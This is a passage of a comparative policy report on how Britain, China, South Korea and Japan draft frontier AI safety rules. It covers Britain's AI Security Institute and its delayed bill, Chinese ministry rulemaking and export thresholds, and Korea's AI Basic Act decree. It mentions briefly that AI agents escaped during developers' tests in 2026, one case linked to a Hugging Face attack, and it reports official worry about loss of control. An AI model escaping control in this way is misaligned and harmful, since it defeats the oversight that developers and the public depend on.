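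Existing regulators apply general laws, such as those on equality and data protection, to organizations that use AI. At least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. None of the three that appeared before a parliamentary committee in February 2026 can approve or refuse an AI product before its release. They asked for more money and a body to coordinate them, and opposed a single AI regulator, which would take over some of their work and so gave them an interest in opposing it. Their proposal is still sensible for AI in hiring or lending, where knowledge of the sector matters, but it does little about an agent that escapes during its developer's tests, before anyone uses it.

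Ministers knew this left a gap. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) said that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. The promised bill was supposed to deal with the rest.

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, immediately abolished DSIT. The government moved AI strategy and AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, and created an AI Taskforce and a prime ministerial adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). AI regulation went to the enlarged business department, according to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, works in both departments and attends cabinet, so he is the main link between the people who test models and those who could write a law about them.

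### From taskforce to institute

AISI began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million from Rishi Sunak's government. It was soon named the Frontier AI Taskforce, and Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired it. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, at the time of the international summit at Bletchley Park. Early recruits included Jade Leung from OpenAI, Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Christopher Summerfield from the University of Oxford. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff.

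The institute's American counterpart, CAISI, gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV. That puts AISI's budget at about $80 million. The November 2026 budget added £500 million for several purposes, including frontier AI testing and cyber defences for schools, hospitals and councils, so AISI will get only part of it.

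Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The new name reflected an emphasis on crime, cyberattacks and weapons. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but loss of control stayed on its agenda.

AISI's access to models depends on developers' agreement and has no statutory basis. At Bletchley the leading companies accepted that governments should help test models before release, and in late 2024 AISI and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before they were released. Access also depends on the US government. In 2026 the Trump administration blocked access to American frontier models for testing bodies outside the United States. By 12 October AISI had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK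 Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

AISI's findings can reach the prime minister within a day, so a lack of expert advice does not explain the bill's delay. AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026 about the growing risks. The next day he told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AISI believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it wasn't certain. His office published AISI's letter (2026) that afternoon.

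### A bill without a text

There are no drafts of the bill to compare, only ministers' statements. Labour's 2024 manifesto pledged binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's planned laws, repeated the aim without naming a bill. In November 2024 Kyle said he would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and give the institute more independence from ministers.

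In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Later that month *The Guardian* reported that ministers were delaying the bill to stay aligned with the Trump administration. Kyle had told the Munich Security Conference the same month that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", and he was still promising legislation in June. The government had not published a consultation by the time he left the post in September, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*. People outside government have therefore had no chance to comment on proposed clauses.

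The bill had also grown from a short one for a few companies into a long one that affected musicians, publishers and newspapers too. Ministers were by then talking about "comprehensive" AI legislation, which would have had to settle a bitter dispute over whether developers may train models on copyrighted work. The wider scope probably made the bill harder to write and to pass.

Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, changed the purpose of the AI legislation promised two years earlier from putting duties on developers to removing obstacles for companies that use AI. She praised a "pragmatic approach on regulation" that spared businesses unnecessary red tape (Kendall, *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*, 2026). In June, she promised to legislate for an "AI Growth Lab", where companies could try out AI products, as part of a Regulating for Growth Bill (*Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*, 2026).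 When a member of the House of Lords asked about AI legislation on 16 July, the minister who answered pointed to the same bill and to AISI (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The government did not revive its promise of a frontier AI bill after the summer's escapes by AI agents, and its AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no such bill. On 12 October Narayan said, "We will legislate wherever necessary," and proposed amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to cover serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, replied that the proposal included no new regulatory power, timetable or duty on developers. She added in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the reporting duty might cover only the victims of an attack, such as hospitals and power companies.

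The language of Burnham's 30 November announcement was much more ambitious than the legislation it promised. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, to be agreed while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Governments would make sure that people can step in when AI goes wrong, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check developers' work, and the technology stays out of the wrong hands. At home, he promised to pass the cyber bill and chair a new cabinet committee on AI, but did not promise a frontier AI bill.

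### Who gets to see ministers

British departments publish quarterly lists of their ministers' meetings with outside organizations, giving the date, the organization and a few words about the purpose of each meeting. The lists are a good place to start, but simply counting meetings can mislead, because a company's meeting about a data centre looks much the same as one about the bill. The lists also omit the meetings of most officials who would write the clauses, and they come out months later, when it may be too late for anyone else to respond.

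At a summit in June 2026, the government signed a joint statement on close collaboration with Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*. Trade unions also attended, but mainly to discuss skills and how employers introduce AI at work. On the Saturday before his November announcement, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and he planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI. His office named no campaigner or union leader among the people he consulted.

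There was a good reason for those calls, since Burnham asked what the companies were seeing in their own research, and nobody else could have told him. But he also asked what governments should do, so the heads of companies he might regulate could advise him on that too.

Campaigners have had more success with backbench MPs. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prohibit superintelligence, drafted a bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September. Sobel also chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which questioned Google, Microsoft and Meta in public before it heard from Narayan, according to its transcript. Anyone can therefore check what those companies told Parliament, but there is no equivalent record of what they tell ministers.

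### The options Parliament wants back

Sobel's committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, reported on 14 September 2026. Developers deal with AISI voluntarily, and regulators cannot test a system before release or block it (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*). The committee wants an AI bill with heavier duties for riskier systems, and a single regulator. The regulator could test new systems before they go on the market and withdraw dangerous ones (Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor, 2026, *AI & Human Rights*). The committee's proposed prohibitions include the development of very powerful AI, such as superintelligence, with the details to follow a public consultation (Mondaq, *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*).

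Sobel's bill would ban superintelligence outright. It defines superintelligence by whether a system could, for example, displace or circumvent human authorities, and whether this could seriously damage national security. It would also restrict "precursors", meaning resources that could contribute to such a system (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). Unlike a compute threshold, the bill's definition of superintelligence would cover a dangerous model that took little computation to train. But officials would have to find out what a model can do before applying the definition, and British law gives them no power to make a developer hand over a model. Bills from backbenchers rarely become law, and this one has no government support.

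A second committee reached similar conclusions by a different argument. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, argues that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. It identifies ten gaps in British policy, which cover nearly every measure a frontier AI law could contain. Whatever the government drafts can now be compared with this list from Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs.

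| Option | Government position by 30 November 2026 | Pressure in Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models for testing | Voluntary, through AISI | Both committees object to the lack of legal powers |
| Incident reports | Serious cyberattacks on essential services within 24 hours; developers asked to be open | Business committee lists mandatory reporting as a gap |
| Power to stop a model | "Kill switch" rejected in September | Both committees raise it |
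| Ban on superintelligence | No bill | Sobel's bill; human rights committee |
| Liability and whistleblowers | Not in Burnham's announcement | Business committee lists both as gaps |

Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* rejects the kill switch, arguing that it would work only with international agreement. That is partly right, since a British order could not shut down a model in California, but it could stop a company from offering the model in Britain.

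Voters probably did not hold ministers back. In YouGov polling cited by City AM, 96% of people wanted audits of powerful systems and 95% wanted a power to shut down unsafe AI. With figures that high, the questions probably did not mention any drawbacks, but there is no sign that voters would punish a government for legislating.

### Two explanations for the delay

For the first two years, DSIT was responsible for the bill as well as for AISI and AI policy, and its secretary of state kept promising to legislate. The department had the experts, the lawyers and a manifesto pledge, but it did not publish a consultation. This weakens the explanation that Britain had strong technical advice but nobody responsible for turning it into law, even though AISI cannot introduce a bill and no minister has to respond to its findings with one.

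On the scale used for New York, divided ownership is a likely cause of delay since July 2026, but not before. AISI is now in one department and AI regulation in another. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that Hogarth, who still chairs AISI, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganize at random, and that Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the break-up of DSIT "a big mistake". Four months later, AISI's website still described it as part of DSIT, though the page may just be out of date.

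The other explanation is that ministers preferred voluntary access and feared that a law would endanger it. AISI's work depends on the companies' goodwill, and a law can more easily force a developer to hand over a model than make its engineers talk frankly about it. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, admitted in LBC's *UK will ‘heed the warnings’ about AI risks* that it was "a difficult situation" because frontier technology comes mainly from the United States and China. Ministers also kept citing the institute when asked about safety. Hansard records that when an MP asked in May how the government was ensuring that companies developed AI responsibly, Narayan mentioned AISI first.

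But no minister has said publicly that AISI would lose its access if Britain passed a law, and the companies' behaviour elsewhere makes this less plausible. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU code, which normally requires outside evaluation, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported compulsory audits in Illinois. Britain also temporarily lost access without passing any law, because of an American government decision. A minister could take that as a reason not to annoy Washington, but it is at least as good a reason not to rely on an arrangement that another government can suspend. This explanation therefore remains unsettled.

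The evidence better supports a simpler account, in which ministers came to care more about growth and good relations with Washington than about the bill. The reports from early 2025 and Kendall's speeches both support it, so it is probably right for the period up to July 2026. Relations with Washington explain less of the delay under Burnham, who has called for the international guardrails that Trump dismisses. He seems to prefer seeking agreement abroad before legislating at home. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these may be the first British text on frontier AI that outsiders can compare with a later draft.

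## China: party bodies, ministries, standards committees and scholars

Like Britain, China has promised an AI law but has not published an official draft. Its ministries have already issued binding AI rules, including rules on chatbots and other generative AI that took effect in August 2023. The generative AI rules mainly control what a system tells the public, so most of them fall outside the definition of a frontier AI safety rule. They are still the best evidence of how Chinese officials write rules on AI, because anyone can compare the draft with the final text.

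### Who can start a rule, and who writes it

The Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party sets priorities. In December 2020 it published a long list of legal problems to deal with by 2025, including recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had spent three years making itself the authority on both. In *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) counts their inclusion as a success for the CAC, which had in effect helped to set the priorities it was given.

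National laws take longer to make than ministry rules. The State Council, China's cabinet, usually sends a bill to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature. The Justice Ministry coordinates the work and drafts some bills itself, according to WAM's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). Ministries can issue their own binding rules without a legislative vote, and most Chinese AI rules are made this way.

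| Body | Main role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Central Committee | Sets priorities | List of December 2020 |
| State Council | Sends bills to the legislature | Yearly legislative plan |
| Standing Committee of the legislature | Passes laws | Revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026 |
| CAC | Drafts rules on online content and generative AI | Measures of 2023 |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy | Announcements on the AI law, 2026 |
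| Industry ministry | Oversees the technology industry and an influential think tank, CAICT | Co-signed rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Science ministry | Oversees research and its ethics | Draft export controls, 2026, with the Commerce Ministry |
| Ministry of Public Security | Runs the police | Drafted the road traffic bill, which covers autonomous vehicles |
| TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee | Writes technical standards and guidance | Safety framework of 2024 |

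Several of these bodies can block a text. The State Council can leave a bill out of its plan, and a ministry can refuse to co-sign a rule. Xi Jinping, the party leader, can stop anything. But Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, found no sign that Xi was managing the details of AI rules. State media had not described him as directing the rules, and the rules lacked his usual uncompromising approach to difficult trade-offs.

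### From public debate to an official text

Sheehan describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. An event or a new technology creates a problem, and Xi's priorities and party ideology determine how officials understand it. Scholars, journalists, think tanks and companies then argue over solutions, and party and government bodies turn some of them into rules. Ideas can move back and forth between the layers.

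The CAC knows a lot about censorship but less about the technical and legal details of AI. It may therefore consult more than a hundred experts on one regulation and ask some of them to draft parts of it. For the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, Sheehan reconstructs the following steps:

1. One of the CAC's bureaus prepares a draft with outside advisers, sometimes in a formal "expert drafting small group".
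2. The other bureaus comment, followed by other ministries.
3. The CAC publishes the draft for public comment.
4. Ministries comment again on the revised text, and some of them co-sign the final version.

The duty to protect delivery workers shows how an idea from outside government can enter a draft. Sociologists, including Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had studied how delivery apps pushed riders to take serious risks. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* used their research in an article that caused a public outcry. The CAC's August 2021 draft required companies to protect workers whose hours and pay an algorithm sets. Advisers on the draft told Sheehan that the article had prompted this clause. He does not name them, so the attribution is likely rather than established on the scale used for New York.

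The riders did not have the same access. Police often detained strike leaders, even as the government adopted rules to address the riders' complaints. People in China can therefore influence a rule by publishing research that officials find useful, but organizing the people that research describes is much more dangerous.

Companies can contribute ideas too. In May 2020 the research institute of Tencent, the company behind WeChat, proposed replacing "deepfake" with the more neutral "deep synthesis". Chinese state media had never used this term, but in January 2022 it appeared in the title of the CAC's draft. Tencent is the likely source, although Sheehan could not establish how the term reached the drafters. The change may also have hurt Tencent, because its report discussed many kinds of AI-generated content and the regulation ended up covering text and image editing as well as face-swapping.

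A third change came from inside the government. The final rules on recommendation algorithms banned using the algorithms for unfair competition, which the draft had not done. The market regulator, which enforces competition law, became a co-signatory after the draft, so it is the likely source of the ban.

These cases support Sheehan's account for the rules of 2021 and 2022. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Chinese leaders at first thought of AI mainly as a set of specific applications, such as speech recognition. This helps explain why the CAC could regulate one use at a time. It is less certain that the same route applies to frontier models, which concern more ministries and matter more to national power.

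### The 2023 measures on generative AI

The CAC completed its deep synthesis rules five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Those rules covered generated text, but the CAC had written them with fake videos in mind. On 11 April 2023 it published a draft of new rules, the *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The final version appeared in July, with "Interim" added to the title.

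| | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI to serve the public in China | Services to the public in China; expressly exempts development and use without such a service |
| Training data | Provider must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
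| Prohibited output | Provider must prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | Provider must act promptly and correct the model; no three-month deadline |
| Security assessment | Every provider, before launch | Services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people |
| Penalties if no other law applies | Fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; suspension or termination of the service | Warning or order to correct; suspension of the service |
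| Issued by | CAC | CAC and six other bodies |

The accuracy duties changed the most in practice. No company could guarantee that a chatbot's answers were true, which Sheehan called an unsolved technical problem. Under the final text, a company can comply by making a serious effort. The fine mattered less, because even 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000) was trivial for a large developer. The threat to suspend a service remained.

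The exemption is the most important change for frontier safety. A laboratory that trains a dangerous model and uses it only internally has no duties under these measures. They probably also wouldn't cover an escape like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, unless the developer was also offering the model to the public.

It is harder to say who softened the draft. Sheehan wrote during the debate that scholars, companies and policymakers were discussing how to keep control of content without crushing a new industry. He names four scholars as notable contributors to China's debates on AI rules: Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, Sun Ping, and Liang Zheng and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. He doesn't credit any of them or any company with a particular change to this draft.

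The list of issuing bodies is better evidence of who softened the measures. The CAC issued the final version jointly with the NDRC, the science, industry, education and police ministries, and the broadcasting regulator. The NDRC and the industry ministry are supposed to promote economic growth, and the final text added clauses encouraging innovation in algorithms and chips and the sharing of computing power, so these two bodies likely helped soften the measures. The CAC may also have concluded from the comments that nobody could comply with its draft. The roles of particular companies and scholars remain unclear.

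### The AI law that keeps being promised

In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would begin preparing a draft AI law. Sheehan wrongly expected that a draft could appear in late 2023 or 2024, since China had also built up to its 2017 Cybersecurity Law through a series of narrower rules. The State Council's 2024 plan listed the law again, but its 2025 plan did not. In November 2026 China still had no national law specifically on AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

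Legal scholars have written their own versions. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led by Zhou Hui published a model law in August 2023. It proposed a national AI office and a "negative list" of AI products and services that would need a permit. A group including Zhang Linghan published another proposal in March 2024, with special duties for "critical AI", including foundation models above a certain size. Caixin reported a third proposal, from Zhejiang University, in October 2026.

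None of these is a government draft, so they can't show what the ministries are considering, but they show that Chinese experts have proposed licensing and extra duties for the largest models. If an official bill omits these options, its drafters probably knew of them and rejected them.

Official promises became stronger during 2026:

- In March the annual report of the legislature's Standing Committee promised only further research on AI legislation, as Cao and Jiang (2026), in *Emerging sectors in legislative focus*, reported. Justice Minister He Rong said the research would speed up.
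- In May the State Council promised in the preface to its yearly plan to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation. A vice minister of justice, Wu Zeng, repeated this at a press conference, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026).
- On 31 July an NDRC spokesman said that the legislative process for the AI law would speed up, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*.
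- On 3 November Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" legislation, together with safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life.

The May plan is the most useful of these documents because its list of bills can be checked against the promise. The plan, as translated in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), lists 14 bills that the State Council intends to send to the legislature and names the bodies drafting each one. The AI law is not among them or the bills in reserve, so the plan does not name a lead drafter for it. The NDRC is a plausible candidate because its officials made the July and November announcements, but the Justice Ministry made similar promises earlier in the year, so it is still unclear who will lead.

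Wang also said that developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and weaknesses, according to the Korean broadcaster SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화* (2026). If this became law, China would have two of the main options for regulating frontier AI, risk disclosure and incident reporting. SBS does not say whether companies would have to tell the public or only the government. It cites Bloomberg's view that the plan reflects official concern about cyberattacks and loss of control.

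China has not yet passed a general AI law, but officials are adding AI provisions to other laws. The revised Cybersecurity Law has provisions on AI, and the road traffic bill that legislators reviewed in August 2026 has a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). On 6 November, the legislature's Standing Committee also ratified the founding agreement of a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

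One advantage of this approach is speed. The CAC supplemented its deep synthesis rules with new ones for chatbots within eight months, which would be very difficult with a national law. Narrow rules also let officials see what works before they extend it. For example, the algorithm registry, in which companies file details of their algorithms and assess their own security, began with recommendation systems and later covered chatbots. The disadvantage is that each ministry writes about the harms it is responsible for, so harm that begins inside a laboratory, before there is any product, may not clearly belong to any of them.

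Nobody in government has publicly explained why the State Council dropped the law from its plan. Officials may have feared slowing an industry they want to lead the world, or the ministries may have disagreed about who would enforce the law. The documents are consistent with either explanation.

### Where frontier risks enter

Severe risks have entered Chinese policy mainly through technical guidance. TC260, whose working groups include companies and research institutes, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The first version covers the risks that AI could assist with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons or escape human control. The framework has no penalties of its own, but a later standard or regulation can adopt its list of risks, much as California's legislators used their expert report.

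The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) can mean either "safety" or "security", so a "safety assessment" in an English translation may be a check for banned political content. Readers have to look at the risks a document lists to tell whether it concerns frontier AI.

A small group of institutions links this work to international debates on AI safety:

- The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions presented around the Paris summit in February 2025, is the country's counterpart to foreign safety institutes. It is a network whose participants include Tsinghua University, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and it has no public legal power to make a developer hand over a model.
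- Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre that also builds models, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety. It proposes "red lines" that a model should never cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning.
- CAICT leads an industry alliance that set up a committee on AI safety and security in September 2023. Sheehan notes that its head, Shi Lin, had also led the group that studied deepfakes and recommendation algorithms before the CAC regulated them, so its work may indicate what officials will do next.

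Xue Lan is probably the best connected of the academic advisers. He chaired an expert committee linked to the science ministry, which published principles for AI in 2019 and ethical norms in 2021, and he later helped to establish the association. The 2021 norms include human control over AI. Xi had already said in 2018 that AI must be "controllable", so Xue did not necessarily put loss of control on the government's agenda. The experts may have persuaded officials to take the risk seriously, or used Xi's term to gain support for a concern of their own.

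The clearest official definition of a frontier model came from the commerce and science ministries, which published draft export controls on 40 technologies on 16 October 2026. Of these, 23 are in AI, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Companies would need a licence to export the core technology of any large model that was trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

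ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) traces the first threshold to President Biden's 2023 executive order and notes that California uses the same figure. The Commerce Ministry said it had referred to international practice, which fits Sheehan's finding that Chinese drafters readily borrow foreign ideas. This threshold has little effect in China yet, because the largest training runs there had used only about 2 × 10^25 operations. The second threshold would apply to more models, since four Chinese models had passed 2 trillion parameters.

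The ministry says the controls are meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. But the controls restrict transfers abroad and would not require developers to test a model before offering it to people in China. ChinaTalk describes the controls on frontier models as mainly a way to protect intellectual property. Part of the draft responds to Meta's attempt to buy the start-up Manus, a deal that Chinese authorities reversed. Safety may well be one reason for the controls, but protecting Chinese technology explains their design better.

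The controls also change our understanding of who makes AI rules. Sheehan expected the CAC's lead to weaken as regulation moved beyond online content, and thought the science ministry might gain influence. Both predictions look reasonable, but he did not list the NDRC or the Commerce Ministry among the main bodies. By late 2026, the NDRC was making the announcements about the general law, and the Commerce Ministry was helping to set thresholds for frontier models.

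### Commenting on a draft, and deciding whether one exists

Chinese ministries regularly ask for public comments, sometimes with short deadlines. The National Data Administration published a draft on data for AI on 26 November 2026 and accepted comments until 6 December. Commenters had to give their name, employer and contact details, according to the law firm Kangxin's *国家データ局、AI向けデータ利用のルール整備へ意見募集* (2026). Having to identify themselves may make engineers hesitate to criticize a ministry.

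etnet's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026) reports that under one clause of the draft, an AI company could argue for reduced liability, or none, if it had followed the law and taken reasonable precautions. In comments on the draft, companies could ask for a broader defence and people harmed by AI could ask for a narrower one.

By contrast, the October export controls partly took effect before anyone could comment. The ministries allowed a month for comments on the list of technologies, but immediately required companies to register exports of everything on it. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the list.

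Influence over whether a draft exists at all is a separate matter. Before the CAC published rules on algorithms and deepfakes, it asked CAICT's industry alliance to study both subjects, and leading companies attended the workshops. Those companies could help define the problem before the public had a draft to read. With the general AI law, even well-informed citizens can respond only to speeches and scholars' proposals. State media still interview legal scholars about the law, as in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), but an interview does not prove that the scholar is advising the drafters.

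Outsiders can see a few parts of the process. They can compare published versions, see which ministries signed the final one, and sometimes infer from the address for comments which CAC bureau led the work. Sheehan used that address to attribute the draft on generative AI to the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau. Some scholars also say publicly that they have advised on a rule.

Outsiders generally can't see the drafts ministries circulate before publication, what each ministry demanded in return for its signature, or the full membership of the drafting groups. They also can't tell whether a senior leader rejected an option in private. The NDRC's promises would sound much the same whether officials had a complete draft of the AI law or only an outline, so a text may already be circulating inside the government.

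## South Korea and Japan: framework laws completed by ministries

South Korea and Japan have each passed a general AI law, which Britain and China have only promised. Both are framework laws, which set out aims, institutions and broad principles and leave the rest to officials. South Korea's AI Basic Act imposes binding safety duties on developers of the largest models, but the science ministry decides which models those are. Japan's AI Promotion Act imposes no such duties, so Japanese officials can only advise and persuade.

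### Nineteen bills become one

Korean legislators first introduced an AI bill in July 2020, according to the OECD (2026). Another bill, from December 2022, lapsed when the National Assembly's term ended in May 2024. Members of the next Assembly introduced 19 bills. The law firm Shin & Kim counted five from the governing party, twelve from the opposition and two from both sides.

The two sides' policy chiefs agreed on 13 November 2024 to pass a law, according to Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill*. The Assembly's science committee merged the 19 bills and approved the result unanimously on 26 November, according to the law firm Yulchon. A week later President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and the Assembly impeached him. The bill still passed on 26 December, with 260 of 264 members voting for it, according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts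 another AI governance regulation* (2025).

Members reached that near-unanimity partly by postponing their disagreements, which left more for the science ministry to decide. In the Judiciary Committee, which reviews bills before the final vote, they argued about the law's scope and about copyright in training data. Some also objected to a clause on government investigations that the merged bill had added. The ministry replied that follow-up legislation could deal with these issues, according to Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*. A senior official later told the same newspaper, in *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"*, that the ministry had decided to "enact the law first and supplement it later" because the technology was growing so fast.

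### One official or eighty experts

The cabinet approved the act on 14 January 2025, and it was due to take effect a year later. Before then, the ministry had to write a presidential decree, a notice on safety duties and four guidelines. It set up six task-force teams to draft them and aimed to publish the drafts by the end of June, according to MLex's *South Korea AI law to take effect in January 2026* (2025).

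Accounts of who drafted the enforcement decree for South Korea's AI Basic Act differ sharply. Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* cites a ministry official who said that the task force included more than 80 private experts and consulted people at 74 meetings. The official didn't name the experts, so it is unclear how many worked for companies that the law would bind. But Asia Economy's *Government Promoting AI, Only One Person in Charge of AI Law* cites an unnamed executive at a Korean technology company who said that a single civil servant was struggling to write the decree with a lawyer's help.

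Both accounts could be true, since eighty people can advise on a text that one person writes. That would make that civil servant the lead drafter, but the claim rests on one anonymous source, so the attribution is open on the scale used for New York. The ministry missed its June target and presented a draft on 8 September.

### Choosing the threshold

The act requires safety measures for AI systems above a compute threshold and leaves the figure to the enforcement decree. The Ministry of Science and ICT chose 10^26 operations. Its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites advances in AI and foreign rules, listing the EU's threshold of 10^25 and California's of 10^26. The ministry chose the looser of the two, although legislators had modelled parts of the act on the EU's law. The threshold is the total number of operations used in training, though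 several English accounts misreport it as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed.

Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* shows that the September draft let the minister set further criteria beyond the initial computation test. Under the accompanying notice, developers of qualifying models are to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, manage incidents and submit the results, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

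The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that when the law took effect on 22 January 2026, the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria for the frontier safety rule. American developers had probably trained models with more than 10^26 operations by then, in which case the additional criteria must have excluded those models. Developers have released much stronger models since January, so some may now meet the criteria.

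The National Human Rights Commission, a state body, had advised the ministry to lower the threshold to 10^25 because no Korean system reached 10^26. Unions, lawyers and digital rights groups supported this advice in the *Korea CSO Joint Statement* (2025). The ministry did not adopt it, possibly because its declared priority was promoting AI and a lower threshold would have been more likely to cover Korean developers.

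### What the comments changed

The public had two chances to comment on complete drafts. In September, the ministry released drafts of the decree, notices and guidelines and asked for opinions. It then held a formal comment period on the decree from 12 November to 22 December. Americans had no such chance to comment on a draft of the White House's testing framework.

CCIA (2025), the American technology association that also wants Congress to preempt state laws, had "serious concerns" about the transparency duties and about how officials would decide which uses were "high-impact". High-impact uses are those, such as medical care or hiring, where AI could seriously affect people's safety or rights. *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* (Lee, 2025) reports that Korean companies said regulation would hurt their competitiveness, while campaigners called the draft "virtually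 non-existent" as regulation.

Two days after comments closed, the ministry announced that it would keep the decree largely as drafted. MLex's *South Korea says AI Act enforcement decree to be finalized soon* (2025) lists the five subjects that drew the most comments, including the safety duties. The ministry promised minor amendments and said it would try to reflect the other main points in its notices and guidelines. Two days was too little time to reconsider the decree, although officials had already heard many of the arguments in September.

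The clearest change between the September and November versions concerned the grace period for fines. The ministry gave no length for it in September but had promised at least a year by November. Companies likely won this change, since they were the ones asking for more time. But Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves. The ministry also did not adopt the Human Rights Commission's position on the threshold.

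### Why nobody pays a fine yet

The law caps fines at 30 million won (about $20,300), and a company can be fined only if it ignores a corrective order. The ministry said it was deferring fines to give companies time to prepare and to avoid confusion in the market. By January it had also decided not to carry out investigations during the grace period, which it said it might extend depending on market conditions and international standards. No company could therefore be fined before late January 2027.

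Min (2025), in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". Legislators had been considering a bill to suspend some of the act's duties, and the ministry gave companies much of what that bill offered without a vote. In September 2025, the Human Rights Commission asked legislators to be cautious about the bill, according to MLex's *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law* (2025).

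The duties are legally in force and many companies will follow them without the threat of a fine, so Min exaggerates a little in calling the law "largely an empty shell". A $20,300 fine would hardly affect a frontier developer anyway. The pause in investigations probably matters more, because without investigating, officials learn mainly what companies choose to tell them.

### The presidential committee and the recruits from industry

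President Lee Jae Myung, who took office in June 2025, had promised to lead AI policy himself. That September he turned the National AI Committee into the National AI Strategy Committee. Shin & Kim report that the committee grew from 45 members to 50 and gained the power to coordinate ministries and check whether they carry out its policies. Min sees the new name as a sign of a shift from oversight to economic growth.

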